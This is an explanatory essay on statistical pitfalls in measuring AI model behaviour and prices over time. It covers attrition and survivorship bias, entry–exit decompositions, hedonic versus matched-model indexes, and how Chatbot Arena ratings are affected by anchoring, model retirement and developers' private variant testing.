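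Part of the explanation is that the initial differences faded. Among the men aged 25 to 40 in 1968 who were still taking part in 1989, 95 percent had been married at the start, compared with 83 percent in the government survey. By 1989, the figures were 86 and 80 percent, so the gap had halved. The panel also followed members' children when they set up their own households, which brought in people who had not, as adults, gone through the same selection.

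Because the recorded characteristics predicted exit so poorly, reweighting the sample to allow for attrition changed the averages only slightly.

This reassurance applies only to averages at one date. Fitzgerald and colleagues had no outside survey to check measures of how individuals change, such as the stability of their earnings. Because men with unstable earnings tended to leave, data on the remaining men may understate how much earnings fluctuate. *Understanding the Mechanism of Panel Attrition*, a later study of the same panel, warns that estimates may be biased if the changes a survey is meant to measure also cause people to drop out. Studies of drift in AI behaviour face the same risk because they also measure change within each unit.

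Mutual funds disappeared at a similar rate to members of the Michigan panel, but the resulting bias was more serious. Carhart and colleagues followed 2,071 American equity funds from 1962 to 1995 and found that, on average, 3.6 percent closed or merged each year. The Michigan panel lost 12 percent of its members in the first year and then about 3 percent a year. The bias was more serious for the funds because those that disappeared had earned about 4 percentage points a year less than the survivors, and had often closed or merged because of poor returns.

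The bias grew with the length of the sample. Leaving out funds that had closed by the end of the sample raised the average return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, 0.37 points a year in five-year samples, and about 1 point a year in samples of more than 15 years. Other researchers obtained different figures with different data. Carhart (1997), in an earlier paper also called *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, cites estimates from 0.2 to 1.4 points.

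Carhart and colleagues attribute the growth in annual bias over longer samples to the way funds close. Funds tend to close after several poor years, so a survivor's return from the final year has counted towards only one decision about closing the fund, while an earlier return has counted towards several. The early years of a survivors-only sample are therefore more strongly selected. If investors judged each fund only on its latest year, the annual bias would be the same in short and long samples.

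On this reasoning, a history of AI behaviour that uses only models still available today could be most misleading about the earliest years. The Michigan panel was protected because people's incomes and marriages changed after they entered the study, and those who stayed gradually came to resemble everyone else. A frozen model's underlying behaviour does not change, so if the models that become unavailable have higher rates of harmful answers than those that remain, the gap will not fade with time.

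### How far the theory carries over to AI models

Verbeek and Nijman's test of fixed effects would have almost no power to detect bias in a panel of twelve models. By their approximation, its power depends on a quantity proportional to the number of units. In the simulated case with the 90 percent error, the test would indicate bias in a panel of twelve about as often as in a panel with no bias.

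Even twelve overstates the number of independent observations. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and one new safety filter may affect all of them on the same day. Their e(i,t) terms then move together, so ten models from two developers don't provide ten independent observations of a trend. Exits also come in groups, as when OpenAI scheduled several older models to shut down on one date in October 2026. A standard error that treats the models as independent will be too small.

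Survey researchers can only guess why a family stopped answering, but AI providers publish the dates when they retire models and sometimes their reasons. If a provider retires every model at a certain age, regardless of how well it behaves, exit may depend on a(i) through the year of training but not on recent changes in behaviour. Fixed effects can handle this, but weighting cannot, because no model past that age remains to represent the retired ones.

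If a model's weights, serving and settings stay the same, and researchers keep the same questions and judge, a second test should give the same result as the first, apart from chance. Researchers can therefore carry the old score forward to a wave in which the model is no longer available. Surveys of people don't have this remedy, because a person who earned $20,000 in 1975 may have earned a very different amount in 1989.

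In the four-model panel, carrying D's score of 40 forward gives a mean of 26.5 instead of a range of 16.5 to 41.5, which shows that the average got worse. But truly frozen models would not all have risen by 2 points on a fixed test, except by chance, so something else must have affected A, B and C, perhaps a serving change. If it would have affected D as well, the right score for D is 42 and the mean is 27. The error here is small, but it could be large after a major change of filter.

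Researchers can therefore use the surviving models to check this method. If other frozen models from D's provider score the same as before, carrying D's old score forward is reasonable. If their scores have changed, D's old score describes a system that the provider no longer ran by the second wave.

Sampling error also matters, particularly if a bad result prompted the retirement. A developer that retires whichever model scores worst will sometimes retire one that scored badly by chance, and carrying its score forward would repeat that error at every later wave. If the true rate is 40 percent, the standard error is about 5 points with 100 independent test requests and about 1.5 points with 1,000.

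### Release date, test date and age

Even a complete panel leaves one ambiguity, which sociologists and demographers know as the age, period and cohort problem. A model's score may depend on when its developer released it (its cohort), when researchers tested it (the period) and how old it was at the time. But these three are tied together:

age = test date − release date

Anyone who knows two of them can work out the third, so a regression can't estimate a separate straight-line effect for each.

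Suppose that, no matter when they are tested, models released in 2024 give harmful answers 30 percent of the time, those released in 2025 do so 26 percent of the time, and those released in 2026 do so 22 percent of the time. One explanation is that each year's new models are 4 points better and nothing else affects the rate. Another is that release year has no effect. Testing conditions could lower every model's rate by 4 points each calendar year, perhaps because providers improve their filters, while each model's rate rises by 4 points with each year of age.

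Both explanations give the same number for every model at every date. For a 2024 model tested in 2026, the second subtracts 8 points for the test date and adds 8 for the model's age, which again gives 30. More models, more waves or fixed effects would not help to choose between them, because a model gets exactly one year older with each calendar year.

Researchers can still identify some patterns. If models of all ages suddenly change by 5 points between two waves, a shift in the test or in how providers serve their models is a better explanation than age. But researchers can't divide a steady drift among the three causes without an assumption from outside the data.

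When researchers run a model themselves from downloaded weights with fixed settings, they can reasonably assume that its age doesn't affect its score on a fixed test, because the weights don't change. If the score changes by more than chance would produce, something in the testing must have changed, such as the judge. Researchers can check public ratings for similar changes by comparing repeated votes on the same pair of frozen models.

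The assumption is weaker when researchers keep updating the test. New questions may refer to events after an older model's training, and new attacks may exploit weaknesses that people have had more time to find in older models. A model's age can then affect its score even though its weights haven't changed.

Short lifespans make the problem worse. The retired Anthropic models listed earlier lasted between 12 and 25 months from the date in their names. Most models from early 2024 were therefore retired before those of mid-2026 were released, so researchers could not test the two groups under the same conditions. Any comparison has to rely on stored scores, the few models that lasted long enough to link the two periods, or an assumption that the testing conditions did not change.

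## Separating continuing models from new ones

Economists who study firms also have to account for those that open and close. A country's average productivity can rise because existing firms improve, productive ones open or unproductive ones close, and economists have several methods for estimating how much of the rise comes from each cause.

### Survivors, entrants and leavers

Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, split the change in an average between an early and a late date into three parts:

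total change = (S2 − S1) + e × (E2 − S2) + x × (S1 − X1)

S1 and S2 are the survivors' averages at the early and late dates. E2 is the entrants' average at the late date, and e is their share of all units at that date. X1 is the leavers' average at the early date, and x is their share of all units at that date.

In the first worked example, where the mean rate of harmful answers fell from 30 to 15 percent, A and B averaged 15 percent in both years, C left at 60 percent and D entered at 15 percent. There were three models in each year, so the formula gives:

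(15 − 15) + 1/3 × (15 − 15) + 1/3 × (15 − 60) = 0 + 0 − 15

The change in the average has three parts. The first is the change testers would have recorded if no model had entered or left. The second is how much new models shift the later average, and the third is the effect of losing the models that left. All 15 points of the fall come from the third part.

From year two to year three, the mean rose by 13 points. If the successors of A and B count as continuing models, the survivors contribute −3 points, D's exit contributes nothing and E's entry contributes +16. If the successors count as new models, no model survives, so the formula can't be used. Analysts therefore have to decide what counts as a continuing model before they start. The units can also be companies, as in an index that scores AI developers on transparency.

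The formula divides a change into parts but doesn't show what caused them. C's developer might have retired C because its customers were about to switch to D, but the whole fall would still count as exit. The survivors' part also includes anything that shifted their scores, such as a new filter or a stricter judge.

An older method, which Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan published in 2001, compares entrants and leavers with the overall average at the early date, which is 30 percent in the example. D's rate is 15 points below that average, so the method attributes a third of that gap, or 5 points of the fall, to D's entry and the other 10 points to C's exit. But the year-two mean would have been 15 percent even without D. Griliches and Regev had earlier used the midpoint of the two overall averages, 22.5 percent, for the comparison.

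| Method | Survivors | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melitz and Polanec | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| Foster and colleagues | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Griliches and Regev | 0 | −2.5 | −12.5 |

The choice of method matters more when survivors are also changing quickly. In Slovenian manufacturing, output per worker rose by about half between 1995 and 2000, or 50.3 points on the logarithmic scale that Melitz and Polanec used. The older method attributes 9.9 of those points to new firms, while theirs attributes −2.3. The new firms were more productive than the average firm of 1995 but less productive than the survivors of 2000, so they lowered the 2000 average.

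A mediocre new AI model could likewise look like progress because it beats an average from a year earlier. The older method does show whether new models are better than what people used to have, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't show whether they are better than the other models now available.

Entry and exit also matter more over longer intervals. Foster and colleagues report that American factories that closed within one year had employed 2 percent of manufacturing workers at the start of the period, while those that closed within ten years had employed 28 percent. Anthropic retired eight of its ten models in one year, so a one-year comparison of AI models can involve more turnover than a ten-year comparison of factories.

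If analysts weight models by use, e and x become shares of traffic. Model E's entry in year three then adds about 1 point to the average if E handles 2 percent of requests and 24 points if it handles half.

The survivors' weighted average can also change when no model does. Suppose A and B keep their rates of 10 and 20 percent, but A's share of their combined traffic rises from half to three-quarters. Their weighted average falls from 15 to 12.5 percent because users have moved to the safer model. Melitz and Polanec separate this effect by splitting the survivors' part into the change in the simple average, which is zero here, and the change in the covariance between the models' shares and scores, which is −2.5 points.

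### Why following only the survivors can mislead

An analyst might try to avoid composition effects by following only the models present at both dates. Statistical agencies often do the same with prices. A matched-model index averages the price changes of products on sale in both periods, so a new product doesn't affect it until its second period.

Tracking only continuing models can hide most of a price fall, as Pakes (2003) found for personal computers in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*. About 85 percent of the models on sale disappeared each year, generally because newer machines had made them obsolete. These models were losing market value fastest, but the matched-model index left them out because they had no second price to compare. That index showed almost no change between 1995 and 1999, while an index that adjusted for quality fell by 15 to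 19 percent a year.

The second kind of index is called hedonic. It uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality, then measures how the price of a given quality changes over time. In its simplest form, the regression is:

log(price) = constant + β × quality + month effect + error

The coefficient β is the increase in log price associated with one more unit of quality. The change in the month effect is the price change at constant quality. It equals the change in average log price minus β times the change in average quality. If new products are better than old ones and cost the same, the hedonic index falls even though no product has become cheaper.

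Computer chips are a more recent example. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, but did so for only about a fifth of those it introduced from 2010 to 2012. With list prices nearly flat, the official matched-model index fell by 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, while their preferred hedonic index fell by 42 percent.

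That result depended on how Byrne and colleagues measured quality. When they replaced performance scores with technical features such as clock speed, the hedonic index also slowed sharply after 2004, much like the official one. Clock speeds had stopped rising, but Intel was improving performance in other ways.

A snapshot of an AI model doesn't change over time, so retesting only the snapshots that were available at both dates can give a flat trend even if every new model is far safer than the last.

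### The price of AI services

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied both kinds of index to AI models that generate text and code. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages, and estimated the models' capability from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Many models had a price but no capability estimate, so the main results use the 355 models that had both by July 2026.

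From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index of price per token (a word or part of a word), which follows only continuing models, fell about 7 percent a year, or 0.07 in natural logarithms. The hedonic index fell about 40 percent a year, or 0.51 in natural logarithms, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.89. On these central estimates, the matched-model index misses 86 percent of the log decline.

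The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. But their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the period, which was worth 0.58 a year in log price according to the regression. Subtracting 0.58 from 0.07 gives the fall of 0.51, so the whole decline came from better models at similar prices.

Most of the cumulative change came in a few steps, with September and February 2025 accounting for half of it. Continuing listings moved the index by no more than 0.002 in either month, so nearly all the movement came from changes in which models were listed. The September entrants included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and the February entrants included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

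The index did not measurably fall from January to July 2026. Its movements over those months added up to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. The annual rate of 0.51 is therefore a poor guide to any particular month. If the period had started one month later, in February 2025, the rate would have been 0.43.

Eight of the fifteen models that entered the data in February 2025 had been released earlier but had no recorded price until then. When Zhu left out the seven newly released models, 57 percent of that month's fall disappeared. Part of the fall may therefore reflect which models the archived pages covered.

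A similar problem affected the first version of the study, which ran to August 2026 and reported a fall of 0.73 a year. August was the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The change of source replaced nearly all of the listings, leaving 286 of July's 295 without a counterpart in August. Among the 203 models with prices in both months, the median price change was zero. Zhu concluded that the apparent fall in August came from the change of source, and ended the main period in July. Zhu made that decision after seeing the August result, and it overrode a rule set in advance, but the turnover in listings supports it.

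The main index counts each listing equally, however many people use it. Zhu could test weighting by use only for 56 models in 2025, using traffic on one marketplace. In that group, the hedonic fall was 1.94 a year without weights and 3.07 with them, so the main index may understate how much the prices users encountered fell. The index also uses list prices, which leave out private discounts, so it may differ from what large customers paid.

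The price of a token also differs from the price of a finished task, since some models use many more tokens than others. The data were not sufficient to determine whether the quality-adjusted price per task rose or fell. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months.

### Why the same ranking can give different rates

A hedonic index needs a measure of quality that is comparable throughout the period. No benchmark covered every model, so Zhu linked older and newer tests through ten anchor benchmarks, which had scores for models from both before and after July 2024. A faulty anchor can cause errors throughout the capability scale.

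One possible fault is contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data and raise its score without making it more capable. Zhu planned to check for this by comparing models released before and after each benchmark was published, but seven of the ten anchors were so old that almost no model predated them. A second check compared the scores of models that had the same estimated capability but were released in different years. Scores differed by release year on six of the nine anchors that this check could cover. Contamination could explain this, but models from different years differ in other ways too.

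Dropping the six suspect anchors left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two rankings, but the estimated rates of decline changed much more.

| How the study handled error in capability | Annual fall in log price, all ten anchors | Annual fall in log price, six anchors dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
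| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The rows differ in how they treat uncertainty about each model's capability. The plausible-values method, which Zhu chose in advance, repeats the calculation with 20 possible capability values for each model. It tends to understate the link between capability and price because it draws those values without using the prices. Regression calibration moves uncertain estimates toward the average for models that entered in the same month. The last row treats every estimate as exact.

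Dropping the six suspect anchors lowered the estimated rate by 0.40 under regression calibration and by 0.51 with point estimates, and both intervals for the drop exclude zero. With plausible values the drop was only 0.17, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.67. The central estimates are still about five times the matched-model rate after the exclusion, but only one of their three intervals excludes zero. The finding that prices fell faster than the matched-model index shows is therefore more secure than any particular rate. The lower rates aren't necessarily correct, because the audit didn't prove that the six anchors were contaminated or that the other four were sound.

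The rates changed because a ranking records only order, while β also depends on the distances between models. With point estimates, the average capability gain was about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the six anchors. But the typical difference in log price associated with one standard deviation of capability fell from 1.00 to 0.48, so the estimated value of the same gain fell by about half.

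Tests of AI behaviour have the same limitation. Suppose three successive models give harmful answers at rates of 30, 20 and 10 percent on one test, and 12, 11 and 10 percent on another. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but the rate fell by two-thirds on the first and by a sixth on the second. The matching rankings support the claim that the newest model is the safest of the three, but they don't establish how much safer it is.

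### Linking panels through overlaps

Products disappear too quickly for statistical agencies to follow one fixed list for long, so the agencies rotate their samples. Pakes describes overlap pricing, in which the agency records the prices of both the old product and its replacement in the same period. It compares the old product's price with the previous period and the new product's price with the next. Multiplying the successive price ratios gives a chained index.

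Overlap pricing keeps a price difference between the two products from being counted as inflation. But it shares a weakness with matched-model indexes, since it leaves out any gain to buyers if the new product is better value.

Researchers can compare old and new AI models in a panel by using models tested in both waves. Suppose that in the first wave, model A gives harmful answers 20 percent of the time and model B 14 percent. A is then withdrawn. In the second wave, B scores 18 percent and a new model, C, scores 11. Comparing C's 11 with A's 20 suggests an improvement of 9 points. But B's weights didn't change, so its rise of 4 points probably came from something else, such as a stricter judge. B was 6 points better than A in the first wave, and C was 7 points better than B in the second, so the linked estimate is an improvement of 13 points.

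This assumes that whatever added 4 points to B's score would have added the same amount to A's. Testing that assumption takes more than one shared model, and it is easier with several whose scores range from low to high.

Errors also build up as the chain gets longer. If each link has an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error after nine links is 2 × √9, or 6 points. A consistent bias grows faster. If every link overstates the improvement by 1 point, nine links overstate it by 9 points.

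Changing a test can change the spacing between scores as well as their overall level. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines two versions of a measure, from the research organisation METR, of how long a task a model can complete with a 50 percent chance of success. Among the seven models scored on both versions, a doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so adding a constant to the old logarithmic scores would not have aligned them with the new ones.

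With only seven models, the estimate was imprecise. The slope between the logarithmic scores was 1.21, where 1 would mean no stretching, and its 95 percent interval ran from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa calculated that detecting a 10 percent stretch reliably would take about 31 shared models, or 23 for a similar link between two knowledge tests. Those figures assume the same noise and spread of scores as in the existing data, so fewer models might be enough if they were deliberately chosen to include strong and weak ones.

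Supermarket data show how far a chained index can drift. In *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025) studied household purchases of food, drink and everyday supplies from 2012 to 2019. A direct comparison of the first and last months covered only 32 percent of spending in the last month, because the rest went on products that households had not bought in the first. But a monthly chained index showed prices falling by 16 percent over the eight years, while a method that compares every month with every other month showed a rise of 2.5 percent.

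One cause was stockpiling: people buy a lot of a product when it is on sale and little of it afterwards, so the price cut gets more weight than the later return to the normal price. Chaining doesn't always cause such a large error, though. A Bureau of Labor Statistics study, *"Chain drift" in the Chained Consumer Price Index* (2021), found only small drift in an official American index between 1999 and 2017.

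Model testing has turnover too, though no close equivalent of stockpiling. Fox and colleagues also tested indexes that compare all the months within a limited window and then join successive windows. These drifted much less than the monthly chain, and product entry and exit were the strongest predictor of the remaining drift. Windows of 25 months worked comparatively well. Most AI models don't stay available that long, but researchers can keep a few downloaded open-weight models in the panel from the first wave to the last. If the linked series implies that testing conditions shifted by 5 points but those models' scores barely moved, one of the links is probably wrong.

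## Ratings from public votes when the pool of models changes

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two models and votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The research group LMSYS launched the site in 2023. Arena, a company formerly called LMArena, now runs it. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its main text leaderboard, which drew on about 9.2 million votes.

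Many of those models were never available at the same time, so voters could not compare them directly. The leaderboard still has to put a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale. Like the linked panels in the previous section, it relies on overlaps between models, but it uses all the overlaps in one calculation.

### How votes become ratings

The share of votes a model wins is a poor measure of its strength, because a model that faces weak opponents will win often. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model i a rating R(i) and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings:

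P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i)) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64 percent chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91 percent. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard by 7 points, which corresponds to about a 51 percent chance of beating the second-place model.

Arena's software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It treats a tie as half a win for each model, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

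Until December 2023, the site used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that standard Elo systems assume a player's performance changes over time. The Bradley–Terry calculation assumes that each model has one fixed strength, which is reasonable for a snapshot. But if a provider changes the model behind a name, the rating blends the old version with the new one. For example, if an update makes a model with 20,000 votes 50 points weaker, its rating will have fallen by only about 10 points after 5,000 more votes.

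The votes determine the gaps between ratings but not their level. Adding 100 points to every rating leaves every difference the same, so the formula gives the same probabilities.

The votes also have to connect all the models. Suppose voters compare A with B, and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. The votes then show the gap within each pair, but C and D could both be 300 points above A and B or 300 points below them. If A and B instead won every vote against C and D, there would be no best estimate, because a larger gap between the pairs would always fit the votes better. The ratings have a unique solution only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

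### What a fixed anchor does

Since votes don't determine the level of the scale, a leaderboard has to set it by some rule. It can set the average rating of the current models to 1,000, or it can fix the rating of one model, called an anchor.

Suppose model A is 100 points stronger than B, and B is 100 points stronger than C. Then C leaves, and D, a new model 100 points stronger than A, enters.

| Rating | Average fixed, before | Average fixed, after | B fixed, before | B fixed, after |
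|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| B | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 900 | gone | 900 | gone |
| D | not yet released | 1,100 | not yet released | 1,200 |
| Mean | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Replacing C with D raises the average strength of the pool by 100 points. If the leaderboard keeps the average rating at 1,000, A's rating falls from 1,100 to 1,000, although A has not changed and still has a 64 percent chance of beating B. If the leaderboard instead keeps B's rating fixed, A stays at 1,100 and the average rises.

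Arena has used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from December 2023, as its anchor. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixed the model's score at 1,114 to compare scores from different periods, and Huang and colleagues describe the leaderboard as using the same anchor. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which has covered method changes since July 2025, listed no change of anchor up to late October 2026, so Mixtral is probably still the anchor, though Arena's current policy doesn't mention one.

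Ratings calculated without the anchor aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public ranking software, comes with an example that has no anchoring step and gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,124. Someone who compared that with Mixtral's 1,114 would conclude that a leading model from 2025 was barely better than one from 2023.

Even with an anchor, new models can change the ratings of old ones if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the votes exactly. Suppose model X wins 76 percent of its votes against Mixtral, which puts it 200 points ahead. A new model, N, wins 85 percent against Mixtral, which puts it about 300 points ahead. The formula predicts that N will beat X 64 percent of the time. If N actually wins 70 percent of its votes against X, no set of ratings can match all three results. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the best fit lowers X's rating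 by about 14 points, although neither X nor Mixtral has changed.

An anchor also can't correct for changes in what voters ask or which answers they prefer.

### Models that leave the vote

Arena withdraws models from voting, often while their weights or API remain available elsewhere. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 public models on the site between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear in few votes.

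Arena's public code listed 47 of the 243 models as deprecated. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had reduced 205 models to almost no votes, and described these as "silently deprecated". The two figures add up to 252, so at least nine models must be in both groups. Arena therefore reduced between 158 and 196 models to almost no votes without listing them as deprecated.

Arena had removed 87.8 percent of open-weight models, 89 percent of fully open-source models and 80 percent of proprietary ones. These figures are not adjusted for age or rating, so they don't show whether Arena treated similar models differently because of their licences. Open models, though removed more often, are the easiest to bring back for a new comparison.

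Under its rules at the time, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues objected that outsiders could not check how Arena applied these rules. They proposed removing the lowest-rated 30 percent within each licence group. That would treat the groups more equally, but each round of removals would still raise the average rating of the remaining models, even if no new model arrived.

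LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the study's other claims but not the number of removals. The company promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones. Its current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives three examples of reasons for removing a model:

- The public can no longer access it.
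- Its series has a more recent model.
- Several providers offer models that are cheaper and strictly better.

Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has withdrawn from voting. Its policy no longer specifies a minimum number of votes or how many better models there must be before Arena withdraws a model, so outsiders still can't predict which models it will withdraw next.

Arena has also lengthened the time that providers must keep a newly listed model available. The first policy, from LMSYS (2024), kept a listed model on the site for at least two weeks. Providers must now keep a model's API open for at least 30 days after launch, or Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. This prevents a provider from winning a high rating with a model that it withdraws days later. The rule does little for long-term comparisons, since a month is a small part of even a short-lived model's life.

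Votes involving a retired model still count. In August 2025, Arena explained that these votes help measure the strength of the remaining models. If models A and D have both faced a retired model C, their results against C help compare A and D.

In July 2025, Arena also began giving more weight to battles that appear less often in its data. Arena says in its policy that scores therefore "remain unbiased" however often it chooses each model. Like inverse probability weighting in panels, this can correct for having few votes on a pair of models, but not for having none. If a model left before users began asking a certain kind of question, Arena has no votes on its answers to those questions.

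### Two simulations of what removal can do

Singh and colleagues used two simulations to test the effect of removing models. One combined a removal with a change in what users ask. It had 2,000 battles among four models, A to D, on two types of task. Most battles in the first half used one type, and most in the second half used the other. The models had different strengths across the two types. For example, B beat D 90 percent of the time on the first type but only 20 percent on the second.

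The simulation ran twice, once with all four models throughout and once with D leaving halfway. Removing D lowered the ranks of A and D and raised those of B and C.

Suppose, for simplicity, that B and D meet equally often in each half, and each half has only one type of task. Over both halves, B wins 55 percent of their battles, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 points. If D leaves halfway, B never faces D on the tasks where D is better, so B keeps its 90 percent record from the first half, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 points.

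Singh and colleagues treat the complete run as the true ranking, which is correct if both halves matter equally. If only current tasks matter, Arena could use just the recent votes. That would rank A, B and C fairly against each other but leave no way to compare them with D.

On the real site, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025, so an older model that was good at Russian might have gained from staying in the vote. But the simulation's reversal from 90 to 20 percent is extreme, and the effect would be smaller for models whose strengths are similar across tasks.

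Singh and colleagues' other simulation tested what happens when too few pairs of models face each other. It used seven models with true ratings from 1,000 to 1,450. When any pair could face each other, 2,000 battles were enough to recover the correct order, but when only some pairs could, the four weakest models came out in the wrong order after the same number of battles.

These simulations show what can happen but do not measure the error in Arena's live ranking. Singh and colleagues set the models' strengths and chose the battles, and they did not show that the real network of votes had split into separate groups.

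A complete break in the chain of battles linking old and new models seems unlikely if Arena follows its current policy of sampling public models at roughly equal rates and reserving at least 20 percent of battles for pairs of public models. A new model should then be paired with many models that have already been paired with older ones. A more realistic risk is that the oldest and newest models are linked only by a long chain of battles, so errors build up. Arena could check this by returning a few retired open-weight models to the vote and seeing whether their ratings against current models match the old estimates.

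### Choosing which models enter

Selection can also affect which models enter a pool. Developers can test unreleased versions of a model on Arena under code names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, if one of these versions meets both the developer's criteria and Arena's rules for release, its score goes on the leaderboard under the official name. The public doesn't see the scores of the versions that the developer rejects.

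Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They identified the developers by asking the models who made them, so some attributions may be wrong. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a provider tested 27 variants before publishing one, which entered the leaderboard in second place.

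The highest-scoring of several variants may be better than the others, or it may have been lucky in its votes. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 20 about 1.9, and the highest of 50 about 2.2.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and reported two inconsistent estimates, about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary of findings and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate and did not come from Arena's data. By LMArena's own analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

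Much of the disagreement is about how much the variants differ. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. LMArena's estimate of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5, roughly the chance error in a rating based on 3,000 votes. LMArena therefore seems to have counted only chance error, while Singh and colleagues also allowed for real differences between variants.

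The part of the boost due to luck shrinks as voters keep testing the released model. If the 3,000 early votes stay in the calculation, an 11-point boost from luck falls to about 1 point after another 27,000 votes. The part due to real differences remains, and LMArena considers it a benefit because the site is helping developers find their best models.

Either part can distort a trend in the ratings of new models. If developers tested one variant per release in 2024 and 50 in 2026, luck alone would raise new models' starting ratings by about 11 points on average. Outsiders can't remove this effect unless they know how many variants were privately tested for each release.

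Singh and colleagues also tried multiple submissions on the real site. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena pointed out that the error margins of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was within normal statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose between scores benefits from this noise. One pair of identical copies is too few to show how large the advantage usually is.

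Developers may also improve a model's rating by training it on Arena data, which they receive when their models take part. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of this data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of the training set. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. LMArena objected that the experiment doesn't show a gain in public votes, because Arena-Hard uses an AI judge. The result still suggests that a model can become much better at Arena-style requests without becoming more knowledgeable.

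Arena still allows private testing of several variants. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after release. The label warns readers that luck may have affected the early score, but it doesn't show how many variants the developer tried.

### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to delete to change the model in first place. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, deleted them and recalculated the ratings. On Chatbot Arena data, deleting 0.003 percent of the votes was enough.

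This is a worst case. Deleting the same number of votes at random would rarely change the leader. The result shows that a handful of votes can decide which model is first when two are nearly level, but not that the whole ranking is unreliable. A ranking based on MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully designed questions, was harder to change.

Arena's routine data cleaning affects far more votes: in July 2025, its filter for repeated prompts removed around 10 percent of those submitted. The filter doesn't target the most influential votes, so its effect should be much smaller than in the worst case. But when only a few points separate the top models, a new filter can change which one ranks first even if no model has improved.

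### Falling ratings mistaken for declining models

In 2026, a developer with the username mayerwin published *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a dashboard that plots the Arena rating of each major AI company's highest-rated flagship model at each date. Its stated purpose was "exposing hidden nerfing" ("nerfing" is a video game term for making something weaker). The page described any fall in rating between releases as "degradation".

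The dashboard's developer, mayerwin, suspected that providers were quietly replacing models with cheaper or more restricted versions after launch. When mayerwin presented the dashboard on the forum Hacker News in *Arena AI Model ELO History*, several readers objected that ratings are relative, so an unchanged model loses more often and its rating falls as better models join. Mayerwin accepted that the data had limitations but called it the "least imperfect proxy" available.

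A falling rating doesn't prove that a model has become worse, as the readers said. Their explanation, that stronger newcomers lower everyone else's rating, fully applies only to a scale centred on the current pool, as in the table above. With Mixtral fixed at 1,114, stronger newcomers don't automatically lower other models' ratings. One reader noted that the other companies' curves did not drop when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in June 2025. Newcomers can still lower an older model's rating if the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes imperfectly, as with X and N.

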